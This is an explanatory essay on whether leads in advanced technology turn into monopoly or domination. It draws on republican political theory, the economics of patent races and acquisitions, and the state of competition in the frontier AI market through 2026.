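# Whether competition in advanced technology tends toward monopoly and domination, and how it can be restrained

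## What monopoly, dominance and domination mean

Competition in an advanced technology usually produces a leader: a company with the best product, or a country with the strongest industry or the most capable weapons. Some leaders keep their position for decades, while others lose it to a newcomer within a few years. Some gain power over the firms or states behind them, and some of those use it to hold back their rivals. Economists have studied this pattern among companies, and historians and theorists of war among states. Artificial intelligence (AI) has brought the two literatures together because companies build the systems while governments, above all those of the United States and China, treat them as a source of national power.

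"Dominance" can mean a large share of sales, a strong army or mastery over other people. People can easily begin an argument using one of these meanings and end it using another.

### Leads, market power and monopoly

A lead is a position ahead of others on some measure, such as sales, test scores or national output. A lead does not by itself give the leader power over anyone, just as a sprinter who is ten metres in front cannot make the runner behind slow down.

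Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or to worsen its terms, without losing most of its customers. A firm can lead its industry and still have no market power if its customers would leave as soon as it raised prices. The only shop in a remote village may have a lot of market power without leading its industry.

A monopoly is a market with one seller, or with one seller whose rivals are too weak to constrain it. Dominance is a looser term. European competition lawyers, for instance, say a firm has a "dominant position" if it has substantial market power, even if smaller rivals survive.

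A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Suppose a water network costs $100 million a year to maintain, however many households it serves, plus $50 per household for pumping and treatment. In a town of a million households, one network would cost $150 million a year. Two networks that each served half the households would cost $125 million apiece, or $250 million together. The term describes a market's costs, whereas "monopoly" describes who is selling and how much the other sellers matter. A natural monopoly can therefore have more than one seller for a time, since two water companies might compete for this town for years before one gave up. A patent or a merger can also create a monopoly in a market that several firms could serve just as cheaply.

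### Hegemony, the singleton and decisive strategic advantage

A hegemon is the nearest equivalent among states to a dominant firm. It is strong enough to shape the rules that other states live under, but those states keep their own governments and armies. Scholars often divide hegemons into benevolent ones, which rely mostly on consent, and coercive ones, which rely mostly on pressure. The paper *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* rejects this division because the labels play down the coercion that benevolent hegemons still use and the consent that coercive ones may have.

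A singleton goes far beyond hegemony. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world government, whether dictatorship or democratic republic, but it could also be a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, or a moral code that everyone followed because everyone else enforced it. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. It could end arms races, which independent powers may be unable to do. But if it went bad, there would be no better-run neighbour to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform.

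A singleton is an outcome, and a decisive strategic advantage is one way to reach it. Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. The holder might choose not to use them, in which case no singleton forms. A singleton could also form without anyone having such an advantage, by general agreement or because all advanced cultures came to share the same values.

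The standard for a decisive strategic advantage is very high. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, stresses that a state can be much more powerful than its opponent and still fall short, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Iraq fits less well because Saddam Hussein's government never returned after American-led forces overthrew it, whereas North Vietnam won its war and the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021. The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might be insufficient today, and that domination may demand much more than the ability to threaten destruction. A state that can destroy its enemy but cannot stop the enemy from destroying it in return does not have a decisive advantage.

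### Domination as unchecked capacity

In ordinary speech, to dominate is to win by a wide margin or to push people around. Many political philosophers instead use "domination" to mean having the unchecked capacity to interfere with others at will, whether or not one uses it. This account is chiefly the work of Philip Pettit, who took it from Roman and later republican writers ("republican" refers to that tradition, not to a party).

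Pettit developed his account of domination in contrast to a more familiar idea of liberty. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1958) describes negative freedom, roughly, as a matter of which doors are open to a person. Berlin held that all the relevant doors must be open, including those the person doesn't want to use. Otherwise a prisoner could become free just by no longer wanting to leave, which is absurd.

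In *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, Pettit (2009) used the same form of argument against Berlin. Suppose that every door is open, but only because a door-keeper happens to like you. He could shut any of them and nobody would stop him. If his goodwill were enough to make you free, you could become free by flattering him, which Pettit finds as absurd as the contented prisoner. He concludes that freedom requires open doors and no door-keeper with the unchecked power to shut them. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he explained the Roman version, in which a slave has a master so gentle and gullible that the slave can do almost anything he likes. The Romans still considered him unfree because he had a master.

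Berlin's view requires only that the chance of interference be low for each option. Suppose a door-keeper is friendly with probability 0.99 and never interferes while friendly, but would certainly interfere if he turned hostile. The overall chance of interference is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1, or 1 per cent, which could satisfy Berlin. Pettit also considers the chance of interference if the door-keeper is hostile, which is 100 per cent. Lowering that second figure takes a restraint outside the door-keeper's own will, such as a court or an organised public, rather than his promises or principles.

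Interference can also occur without domination. Thomas Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes a drinker who gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at a day's notice. The friend then restricts the drinker's choices, but on terms the drinker set and controls. Pettit thinks a state can likewise restrict its citizens without dominating them, provided they really control it.

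### The view that only harm counts

Critics think that Pettit's definition catches far too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) collects their examples: a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours but never will, a gifted talker who could persuade the gullible out of their savings, and a nurse who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. It seems odd to class all of them with slave-owners. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman would count only "actual or attempted arbitrary interference" as domination. Ordinary usage gives her some support. If Columbus had sailed along the coast of the Americas without landing, few people would call the result European domination, however helpless the inhabitants might have been.

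Defenders of Pettit can answer part of this. A nurse who would go to prison for harming a patient does not have an unchecked capacity to do so, even if she is physically able to. Friedman's remedy also has the awkward result that a woman who avoids a violent husband's interference by constantly placating him would not count as dominated, although she arranges her whole day around his moods.

Simpson raises a deeper objection with the case of a slave who has three benevolent masters. None of them could coerce him alone, but any two could do it together. The slave acts as he pleases only because no two of them choose to combine, and by Pettit's own reasoning their kindness does not protect him. Simpson argues that everyone in society is in the same position, since some group of other people could always combine against them, so on Pettit's account nobody is ever free. Frank Lovett, another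 republican theorist, replies that a group has the relevant power only when its members have already solved the problem of acting together, or are about to, so strangers on a street lack it. The objection is in any case much weaker for rivalry between companies or states, because a company or a state is already organised to act. It still matters for alliances, which may or may not hold together when a member calls on them.

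Writers also disagree about whether equals can dominate each other. Andreas Schmidt imagines two perfectly matched gunslingers and argues that each dominates the other, since whoever draws first can end all the other's choices. Others reply that domination always involves unequal standing. Schmidt's example depends heavily on the first shot being final. If the victim could still fire back, fear of the return shot would be an external check on both men, and neither could act with impunity.

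### Three cases

A firm with 90 per cent of sales can have hardly any market power if rivals can easily enter and leave its market. William Baumol's *Contestable Markets* (1982) analyses the case where entry is absolutely free and exit costless. This means that a newcomer has no disadvantage in production technique or in how buyers see its product, and can recover whatever it spent to enter when it leaves. Suppose that the big firm's full cost, including a normal return on capital, is $10 a unit and that it charges $12. A newcomer with the same cost can charge $11.50, take the customers, and leave with the profit as soon as the big firm reacts. The threat of such entry prevents the big firm from holding its price at $12, so nobody is at its mercy despite its lead in sales. By the same reasoning, even a sole seller would earn no more than a normal profit. Baumol offered the model as a benchmark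 and said that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable. The usual obstacle is sunk costs, because a firm that cannot recover its money on leaving will be more reluctant to enter.

A firm with only 30 per cent of sales may control an input everyone needs, such as a component that no one else can make. Its rivals share the other 70 per cent, and all of them buy the component from it. The market for the final product looks competitive, but the firm has a monopoly on the component and can hurt every competitor by raising the price or refusing to supply it. If no contract, regulator or substitute limits this power, the firm dominates its rivals in Pettit's sense from the start, even in years when it supplies them all promptly at a fair price. They would have reason to avoid displeasing it, perhaps by staying out of the product lines it cares about. Friedman would object only once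 the firm refused to supply them or threatened to. If a court will enforce supply on fair terms, the domination shrinks or disappears, even though the firm keeps its 30 per cent share and remains the only maker of the component.

The last case is a benevolent state that has a decisive strategic advantage because no coalition could resist it. It is also a singleton if it acts as the highest authority and prevents challenges, but not if it has merely left that option open. On Friedman's view, it dominates nobody as long as it leaves the others alone, while on Pettit's it dominates them even then, just as the kindly master does. Democracy and strong courts would not by themselves protect foreigners from domination, because those checks belong to the state's own citizens. A foreigner who relies on those citizens to restrain their government depends on their will instead, unless she has some hold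 over it herself.

### The argument in three premises

With these terms in place, the worry about competition in advanced technology can be put as an argument with three premises.

- Growth: leads in advanced technology grow.
- Conversion: a large enough lead converts into power over rivals.
- Motive: whoever holds that power has reason to use it against them.

AI is the main case, and the argument uses three terms from that field. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, "general" meaning that one system can write software, summarise case law and answer questions about chemistry. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run these models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, which makes it expensive. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI research so much that progress speeds itself up. Mateusz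 describes systems becoming good enough at research to replace people as its main driver, then building more capable successors that repeat the process. Many copies would work at once, much faster than humans. He adds that nobody knows what conditions this would require or where it would stop.

People often defend the three premises together. Pimpale observes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that much thinking about AI policy assumes a sufficient lead in AI would let one actor disempower every opponent, which is the most extreme form of the conversion premise. Mateusz similarly complains that advocates of an American race for advanced AI conflate four claims: that a world-dominating AI is possible in principle, that the United States could build it soon, that American supremacy would be good, and that racing is the best policy even after China reacts. Only the last usually gets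 any discussion.

Yet any of the premises could hold without the others. If growth held but conversion did not, a country might pull steadily further ahead in AI and grow rich on it while its rivals kept armies and suppliers good enough to refuse its demands. If conversion held without growth, the leader's margin would tend to shrink, and the danger would lie in a brief period when it happened to be wide enough for the leader to impose its demands. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a simulation study, uses its title term for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower cannot restore the balance in any relevant time. It finds that early leads fade under some conditions and compound under others, so growth may well hold in one industry or decade and fail in the next.

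The motive claim is conditional, so it could be true of a power that nobody ever acquires. It could also be false even if the other two claims came true. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports that Bostrom thinks many factors keep people from exploiting a decisive advantage, including a reluctance to risk everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. "Has reason to" is also weaker than "will", because a leader may have a reason to crush a rival but better reasons not to.

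Pettit's account of domination needs only the growth and conversion premises, while Friedman's also needs the motive premise. Friedman locates all the damage in interference, so a leader with the power to interfere but no motive to do so would be no great concern. For Pettit, people are dominated once a lead has become unchecked power over them, because they then live by the leader's permission. The leader's motive affects only how badly they will fare.

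Restraints can act on growth, conversion or motive. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its leader to others, acts on growth. It happens when engineers change employers, laboratories publish, spies steal, and some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A second supplier acts on conversion, as does a regulator who can order a firm to deal with its competitors, or a weapon that makes a small state too dangerous to coerce. Trade that the leader would lose by attacking its rivals acts on motive, and so does an agreement if the others can detect and punish a breach. Restraint that rests only on the leader's good character also acts on motive, but Pettit would say that it does not reduce the domination.

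## When market leaders exclude rivals and when they are overtaken

Economists have two main accounts of how a firm's lead might last or grow. In the first, a technology improves as more people use it, so early success brings further success without anyone planning it. In the second, the leader pays to keep rivals out because it has more to lose from competition than they have to gain. Other economists have used very similar models to conclude instead that leaders tend to lose their place. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about how inventions happen and what the leader would earn if it did nothing.

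### How an early lead locks in

A technology has increasing returns when each adoption makes it more attractive to the next adopter. This can happen because manufacturers learn from experience and fix faults. Users may also benefit from each other's adoption. The reference entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it. W. Brian Arthur's article *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed that under increasing returns, random early events can lock an economy into one technology, which may not be the best one.

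Arthur had worked through the model in a 1983 paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. It has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of buyer. Suppose that A is worth 10 and B is worth 6 to the first type, that the second type has the opposite values, and that every purchase of a technology adds 1 to its value for later buyers. Buyers arrive in random order, and each takes whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. At first each type buys its favourite, so the gap between A and B moves up and down at random. If either technology gets five buyers ahead, it becomes the better choice even for people who started out preferring the other, and everyone buys it from then on. With these numbers, this takes 25 buyers on average, so a chance split of 15 to 10 could decide which technology wins a market that later serves millions.

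The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike, and technology A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 each time someone buys it, while B starts at 8 and gains 3. Everyone buys A. After ten purchases A is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 38 if the same ten people had bought it. A subsidy of slightly more than 2 would have persuaded the first buyer to choose B, but the eleventh buyer would need more than 12.

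Real cases are harder to judge because nobody can rerun history. Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Christopher Sholes designed in 1873 to stop the typing bars from jamming. Arthur calls it "manifestly inefficient" for modern typing and cites a report that the rival Dvorak layout is 35 per cent faster. *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, argues that the evidence for Dvorak's superiority was weak and came partly from Dvorak himself.

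Even where lock-in is real, it may not produce a monopoly. Arthur assumes that both technologies are open to all and that nobody can manipulate their prices, so his model is about which technology wins, not which firm. Petrol engines beat steam engines in cars, but many companies made petrol cars. A firm gets a monopoly from lock-in only if it owns the winning technology or controls something the technology needs. Two technologies can also share a market if their improvements run out, or if growth makes the popular one more expensive. Hydroelectric power, for instance, gets more expensive as the good dam sites are used up.

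### Why a monopolist may outbid a newcomer

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery's 1982 argument depends on ownership of the new technology. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, and a newcomer could enter with a new patented technology, after which each firm would earn 30. The monopolist would pay up to 70 to keep the newcomer out, since it would lose that much if the newcomer entered. The newcomer would pay at most 30 to enter. If the two firms bid for the patent, the monopolist wins it, and need not use the technology, because owning the patent is enough to keep the newcomer out.

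In general, the incumbent bids more whenever monopoly profit exceeds the sum of the two duopoly profits:

monopoly profit − incumbent's duopoly profit > entrant's duopoly profit

This usually holds because competing firms cut prices to take each other's customers. In this example, competition reduces the industry's total profit from 100 to 60. Customers benefit from the lower prices, but they take no part in the bidding. The condition can fail if the newcomer would mostly serve customers the incumbent cannot reach. If the newcomer would earn 80 while the incumbent still earned 90, the incumbent would pay at most 10 to exclude it.

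Gilbert himself later noted in a survey of the field, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), that the result depends on several assumptions. The highest spender must be nearly certain to win the patent, the patent must be the only way into the market, and the incumbent must be the only firm with the old technology. The two firms must also be unable to strike a deal after one of them has won.

Stephen Salant challenged this last assumption in his *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* (1982). If the newcomer wins the patent, the two firms can earn 60 between them as competitors, or 100 if one sells out to the other. They therefore have 40 to gain from a deal, if no competition authority blocks it. If they split the gain evenly, each ends up with 50. The patent is then worth 50 to the newcomer and also 50 to the incumbent, who gets 100 by winning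 and 50 by losing. Since the patent is worth the same to both, the firm that is better at research should win it. One firm still ends up with the whole market, but Salant saw no more reason to expect that firm to be the old monopolist than the newcomer.

### The profit a monopolist already has

Kenneth Arrow, by contrast, had argued twenty years earlier in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than an outsider does. Suppose an invention would bring in 150 for whoever holds it. A monopolist who already earns 100 gains only 50 from it, while an outsider gains the full 150. Economists call this the replacement effect, since part of the monopolist's new profit replaces the old. Arrow showed this for inventions that lower the cost of production, whether the saving is large or small.

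Arrow disagrees with Gilbert and Newbery because they make different assumptions about what happens if the monopolist does nothing. Arrow assumes that only the monopolist can invent in its market, so it would keep its 100, while Gilbert and Newbery assume that a rival would take the invention.

Suppose now that a rival is ready to take the invention worth 150, and that the invention would make the old product worthless. Economists call such an invention drastic. A monopolist that passes it up is left with nothing, so winning is worth 150 to both the monopolist and the rival. If the old product would still compete, the rival might earn only 80 and leave the monopolist 20. Winning would then be worth 130 to the monopolist (150 minus 20) and only 80 to the rival. Gilbert points out that some monopolists have a further advantage with new products because they can sell the old and new versions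 side by side to different customers.

### Why uncertainty favours the outsider

The firm that spends the most on research, unlike the highest bidder in an auction, may still discover nothing. Jennifer Reinganum built a model in which spending only raises a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment. In her model, the incumbent spends less than its challenger when the invention is drastic.

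The reason is the one Arrow gave. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival would make the 150 invention if the incumbent did not. In that case the incumbent would have lost its existing profit, so making the invention itself is worth the full 150. Otherwise the invention only replaces a profit of 100 that the incumbent would have kept anyway, and is worth 50. The average is 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 50 = 90, while the outsider still stands to gain 150. In her reply to Gilbert and Newbery, *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984), Reinganum concluded that the incumbent will win the patent less than half the time, and that lasting monopoly is much less of a worry than the earlier analysis suggested.

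Reinganum also extended the model to many challengers and a series of drastic inventions. The current leader again invests less than each challenger. With nine challengers, the leader has less than a one in ten chance of making the next discovery, so leadership passes quickly from firm to firm. But when the old technology is a close substitute for the new one, Gilbert finds plausible examples in which the incumbent invests at more than twice the rate of a potential entrant.

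Firms in Reinganum's model also learn nothing from their past research. A firm that has worked on a problem for ten years has the same chance of solving it tomorrow as one that started today and spends as much. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied races in which experience does count. In their first model, a firm's chance of success depends on how long it has been doing research, and the prize is large enough to support one firm's research but not two. Neither firm can speed up, so one that starts a day earlier stays a day ahead. It will also be the first to reach the point where carrying on is worthwhile even against a competitor. The follower can foresee that it will have to give up then, so it gives up at once, which means that any head start, however small, produces a monopoly in research.

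The result changes if a follower can jump ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues consider research in two stages, where the first firm to make a preliminary invention moves on to the second stage. A firm that is behind may get lucky in the first stage and become the favourite, so staying in the race can be worthwhile. Secrecy has a similar effect. If the leader learns of its rival's progress only after a delay, the rival can put in extra effort and pass it before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks towards zero, the leader regains its ability to deter all rivals.

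A leader with a lot of experience may also cut its research spending. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski that Gilbert describes, the leader relies on its stock of knowledge while the follower spends more to catch up. This always happens when experience has diminishing returns. When the returns are increasing, the follower spends more only once it has enough knowledge of its own.

### Buying the newcomer

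A monopolist that loses a research race may still be able to buy the winner. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) study purchases that firms make to shut down another firm's project. By Arrow's argument, the buyer has little reason to finish a product that would take sales from its own. By Gilbert and Newbery's, it has a strong reason to pay to keep others from getting that product. One example is Questcor, which had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug used for infantile spasms. In 2013 it bought the American rights to develop a synthetic competitor, but did not develop it.

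To find out how common this is, the three economists followed more than 16,000 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies over about 25 years. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of condition by the same mechanism. After the purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to be developed further than projects bought by firms without an overlap. The two groups had developed in much the same way before they were bought, so it is unlikely that the buyers had simply picked up failing drugs. The economists estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 per cent of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, or about 46 to 63 a year.

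The study infers the buyers' motives from what they did. Overlapping purchases cluster just below the deal size at which American firms must notify the competition authorities. The drop in development was concentrated where the buyer faced few competing drugs and its own patent had a long time to run, which is where a new competitor would cost it the most. A more innocent explanation is that a company already selling a similar drug may be quicker to recognise a bad one, but this would not explain the clustering and would not easily explain where development fell.

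Evidence from the technology industry is much less clear. In *Mergers in the Digital Economy* (2021), Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch examined 175 acquisitions by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft and found only one that might qualify as a killer acquisition. The buyers had closed most of the products they bought, but Gautier and Lamesch think the buyers mainly wanted the technology and staff. They may well be right, but such a purchase still removes a possible competitor.

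Buying out one newcomer can also attract others. If entering the market costs 40 in the earlier example, where the monopolist earns 100, a newcomer that expects to stay and compete will not enter, because competing would bring in only 30. But if it expects the incumbent to buy it out for 50, as in the even split above, it will enter and make a profit of 10. Its threat to stay is credible because it has already spent the 40, and competing would bring in 30 rather than nothing.

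One such purchase leaves the incumbent with 50, more than the 30 it would earn by sharing the market. A second purchase at the same price would leave it with nothing. Buyouts therefore protect a monopoly well only if something else limits the supply of newcomers, such as a scarce input or a patent that is hard to work around. Cunningham and colleagues call the overall effect on society ambiguous because the prospect of a sale may lead people to start more drug projects, though it may also distort which ones they choose.

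### Competition and the effort to innovate

The models so far compare one incumbent with its challengers. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied how the intensity of competition affects innovation across whole industries. They found that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an inverted U. In their 2002 working paper, they tested the idea on British firms' patenting at the American patent office.

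In their explanation, the effect of competition on innovation depends on how far apart the firms are in technology. Suppose two firms with equally good technology each earn 40 when competition is mild, and either would earn 100 by getting ahead, a gain of 60. If fierce competition reduces their profits to zero while they are level, the gain rises to 100, so they try harder to innovate. Fierce competition can have the opposite effect on a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing. Catching up would bring it 40 under mild competition but nothing under fierce competition, so it may give up.

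The balance depends on how many industries have technologically level firms and how many have a leader and laggards. More competition pushes level firms to innovate, but once one gets ahead, the other has less reason to follow. The model therefore predicts that the average technological gap between leaders and followers grows with competition. Gilbert reports a similar result from Jan Boone's model, in which the most efficient firm values a cost-saving invention most when competition is aggressive, and the least efficient firm values it most when competition is weak. Fierce competition can thus help create a dominant firm, so competition alone may not prevent dominance.

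The inverted U has not held up everywhere. Aamir Hashmi's *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013) used data on American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relation between competition and innovation. He suggested that the British results differed because firms in British industries were more evenly matched. Gilbert's survey, however, found little evidence that monopoly encourages new products and some evidence that competition does. Successful innovation also changes how concentrated a market is, so a correlation between the two can't easily show which caused which. The exact curve seems a poor guide to any particular industry, but the distinction between evenly matched firms and laggards is still useful.

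### Conditions for lasting monopoly and for overtaking

Large innovators often persist. Kiedaisch, whose growth model has persistent leaders, cites a finding that the 200 American firms with the largest research budgets in 1976 still accounted for more than a third of the country's research spending in 2003. He also cites a review of 33 studies, of which 25 found high persistence in innovation and two found low persistence. This is some evidence against the view that leaders are constantly overtaken, but a firm can keep a large research budget for decades while losing the market that made it rich.

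Theory predicts a lasting monopoly when the leader can foresee a rival's entry and reliably outspend or buy the rival. That is easiest when there are few ways into the market and the next invention will only improve on the existing product, so that a rival's entry would destroy much of the industry's profit. A head start in research also protects the leader if experience is essential and rivals can neither skip a stage nor hide their progress. Increasing returns help too, provided the leader owns the technology that benefits from them.

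Overtaking is more likely when discovery depends heavily on luck and the invention would make the leader's product obsolete. The number of established firms also matters. Gilbert cites work by John Vickers showing that when many similar firms already share a market, a newcomer has more reason than any of them to bid for a small improvement, because none of them has a monopoly to protect. A monopolist does have a monopoly to protect, but it will compete for an invention only if it expects someone else to get it first. A monopolist that sees no serious rival has the least reason to replace its own product, and is vulnerable if it has misjudged the competition.

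## Whether the AI market is moving towards monopoly

The market for frontier models has some features that would protect a leader and others that would help rivals overtake it. Training costs so much that few firms can try, but rivals have repeatedly passed the leader. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025) describes how such a market could end up with one dominant firm, although competition was fierce when they wrote it.

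### Why the costs favour a few large firms

A developer first pre-trains a model on a huge body of text and other data, which gives it general skills. Fine-tuning the model for a particular use, such as answering medical questions, costs much less, and each answer then costs little to produce. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) from GPT-4o, which was probably close to what it cost to run.

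If customers buy 1.3 trillion tokens from a model with those training and running costs, training adds $10 to the cost of every 100,000 tokens. If they buy 130 trillion, it adds 10 cents. The firm with a hundred times the sales could break even by charging $1.10 per 100,000 tokens, while its smaller rival would have to charge $11. A developer can also spread the training cost across many industries by selling the same pre-trained model to publishers, travel agents and software companies. Economists call this second saving an economy of scope.

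The number of firms that can survive depends on how training costs compare with what customers pay above running costs. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, each firm needs one a year, and customers together pay $10 billion a year above running costs. That is enough to support ten equal firms. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on compute for frontier models had been roughly tripling each year. If training costs keep tripling while the $10 billion only doubles each year, the market will support four firms after two years and one after four. If the $10 billion triples as well, it will still support ten. Korinek and Vipra see rising training costs as a growing force towards natural monopoly, but think it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

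Money may not be enough for a newcomer to enter the market, because compute, data and skilled staff are all scarce. Researchers prefer employers who have plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. Data has also become harder to collect. A study that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. Such blocking favours companies like Google and Meta, which can train on material from their own platforms. Developers can replace some of the missing data with model-generated text, but that takes more compute.

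### How the market could tip

A market tips when competition among several firms gives way to dominance by one or a few. Many digital platform markets tipped after years of price wars and heavy losses, which investors funded because each hoped to own the survivor.

Korinek and Vipra doubt that all the forces that tipped those markets apply to AI models. Network effects are much weaker, since someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a stranger joins. Data from users can improve a model and so attract more users, but it isn't the main source of quality. If extra data soon stops helping, a lagging firm may gain more from its next million users than the leader does. Habit probably protects a leader better than network effects or user data, because many people won't bother to try another product.

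They also describe a force toward monopoly that platforms lacked. A lab with the best model can use it to write code and do research for the next one, which would widen the lab's lead unless further progress gets harder too quickly. In the extreme case, this becomes an intelligence explosion.

Korinek and Vipra's other main concern was vertical integration, in which one company controls several stages of production. A company that owns data centres and also develops models could deny computing to competing developers. They worried that Microsoft, which was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while building its own models, could use that position to "strangle OpenAI". Integration can also benefit customers. If a chip maker and a model developer each add a profit margin, the customer pays both, whereas a merged company may find it profitable to charge less.

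### What they observed in 2024

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. But by November 2024, 16 labs had made models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard where users judge which of two models answered better.

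The leaderboard's scores convert into the chance that one model beats another:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in score.

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so users would prefer its answer only about 55 per cent of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI was in third place 17 months after he founded it. Korinek and Vipra took its rise as a sign that the market was contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". However, the market is far from Baumol's model, in which exit is costless. A newcomer that fails can rent out its data centre, but it cannot recover what it spent on training its model.

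### Chips, data centres and applications in late 2026

Chips are the most concentrated layer of the industry. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the processors on which most developers train their models. That figure leaves out the specialised chips that Google designs for itself. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, Nvidia still had the largest share of AI chips in late 2026, but AMD had signed billion-dollar deals with several labs and cloud companies, and Google was designing processors with Broadcom. The largest customers can therefore threaten to buy elsewhere or make their own. Small labs lack this leverage, and in a shortage they depend on Nvidia's willingness to supply them.

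Data centres belong to a few very large companies, some of which compete with their own tenants. In spring 2026 Anthropic was so short of compute that it raised prices and tightened its usage limits. It then rented capacity at Colossus, a data centre owned by SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February. Musk had called Anthropic "evil" less than three months before the deal. By December Anthropic was reportedly paying $1.25 billion a month. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) took the deal as a hint that xAI might be dropping out of the race for frontier models, which now looks premature given how much SpaceX went on to spend on AI. The deal does suggest that an owner of scarce compute may prefer collecting rent from a rival to leaving it short of capacity.

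Some of the exclusive ties that worried Korinek and Vipra have also loosened. Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement in 2026 so that OpenAI could sell its models through Amazon and other cloud providers, as the news digest *China shuts down Manus acquisition* reported. In 2024 OpenAI asked its investors, including Nvidia, not to fund its rivals, but by late 2026 Nvidia was backing both OpenAI and Anthropic.

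The market for applications is easier to enter because a start-up can pay to use another company's model. But most of the best-known AI programming tools belong to companies that also develop models. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules. Cursor was a prominent independent competitor until SpaceX bought it.

### Frequent changes among a few leaders

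Leadership in frontier models changes quickly. GPT-4 held first place for about a year on the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many test results. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and from then until June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This is good evidence against a strong form of the growth premise, because if having the best model let a lab pull steadily away, stays at the top should have grown longer.

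However, the count is of models, so it also rises when a company replaces its own model. In Epoch AI's list of reasoning models that set records from September 2024, the first five are o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI made the rest, so the lead moved from one company to another in only two of the four changes. Some of the margins are also too small to be sure which model was ahead. Epoch put o1 at 142.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, but o1's plausible range goes up to 143.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's starts at 142.6.

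Labs also choose when to release a model. Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI repeatedly released an update shortly after a competitor took first place. Some of the turnover may therefore come from labs holding back improvements until they need them. An index of released models can't show how far ahead a lab is with a model it hasn't released.

Even when the lead really changes hands, the group competing for it may be closed to newcomers. If three companies each release a new best model every five months, at evenly spaced dates, the lead will change about every seven weeks even if no fourth company ever gets near the top. Frequent changes show that the leaders can catch each other, but whether anyone else can catch them depends on the cost of entry, which may rise while the contest at the top stays close. The leading group is also narrow by country. Epoch AI found that American developers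 had made every model at the frontier since 2023.

The leading companies' strongest outside competition may come from open-weight models, which Epoch estimates are about four months behind. A customer who can make do with slightly older capabilities can download one and run it on rented chips, so the leaders can charge a large premium only for what the free models cannot yet do. A lag this short would be very hard to reconcile with a monopoly over AI in general.

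This competition lasts only as long as someone pays to train open-weight models and gives them away. Meta did so with its Llama models partly because it earned its money from advertising and lost little by releasing them for free. It had also started late, and Korinek and Vipra think releasing its first model this way was the only way to make it matter. A company in that position may well stop giving its models away once it has one good enough to sell.

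### Why falling prices prove little

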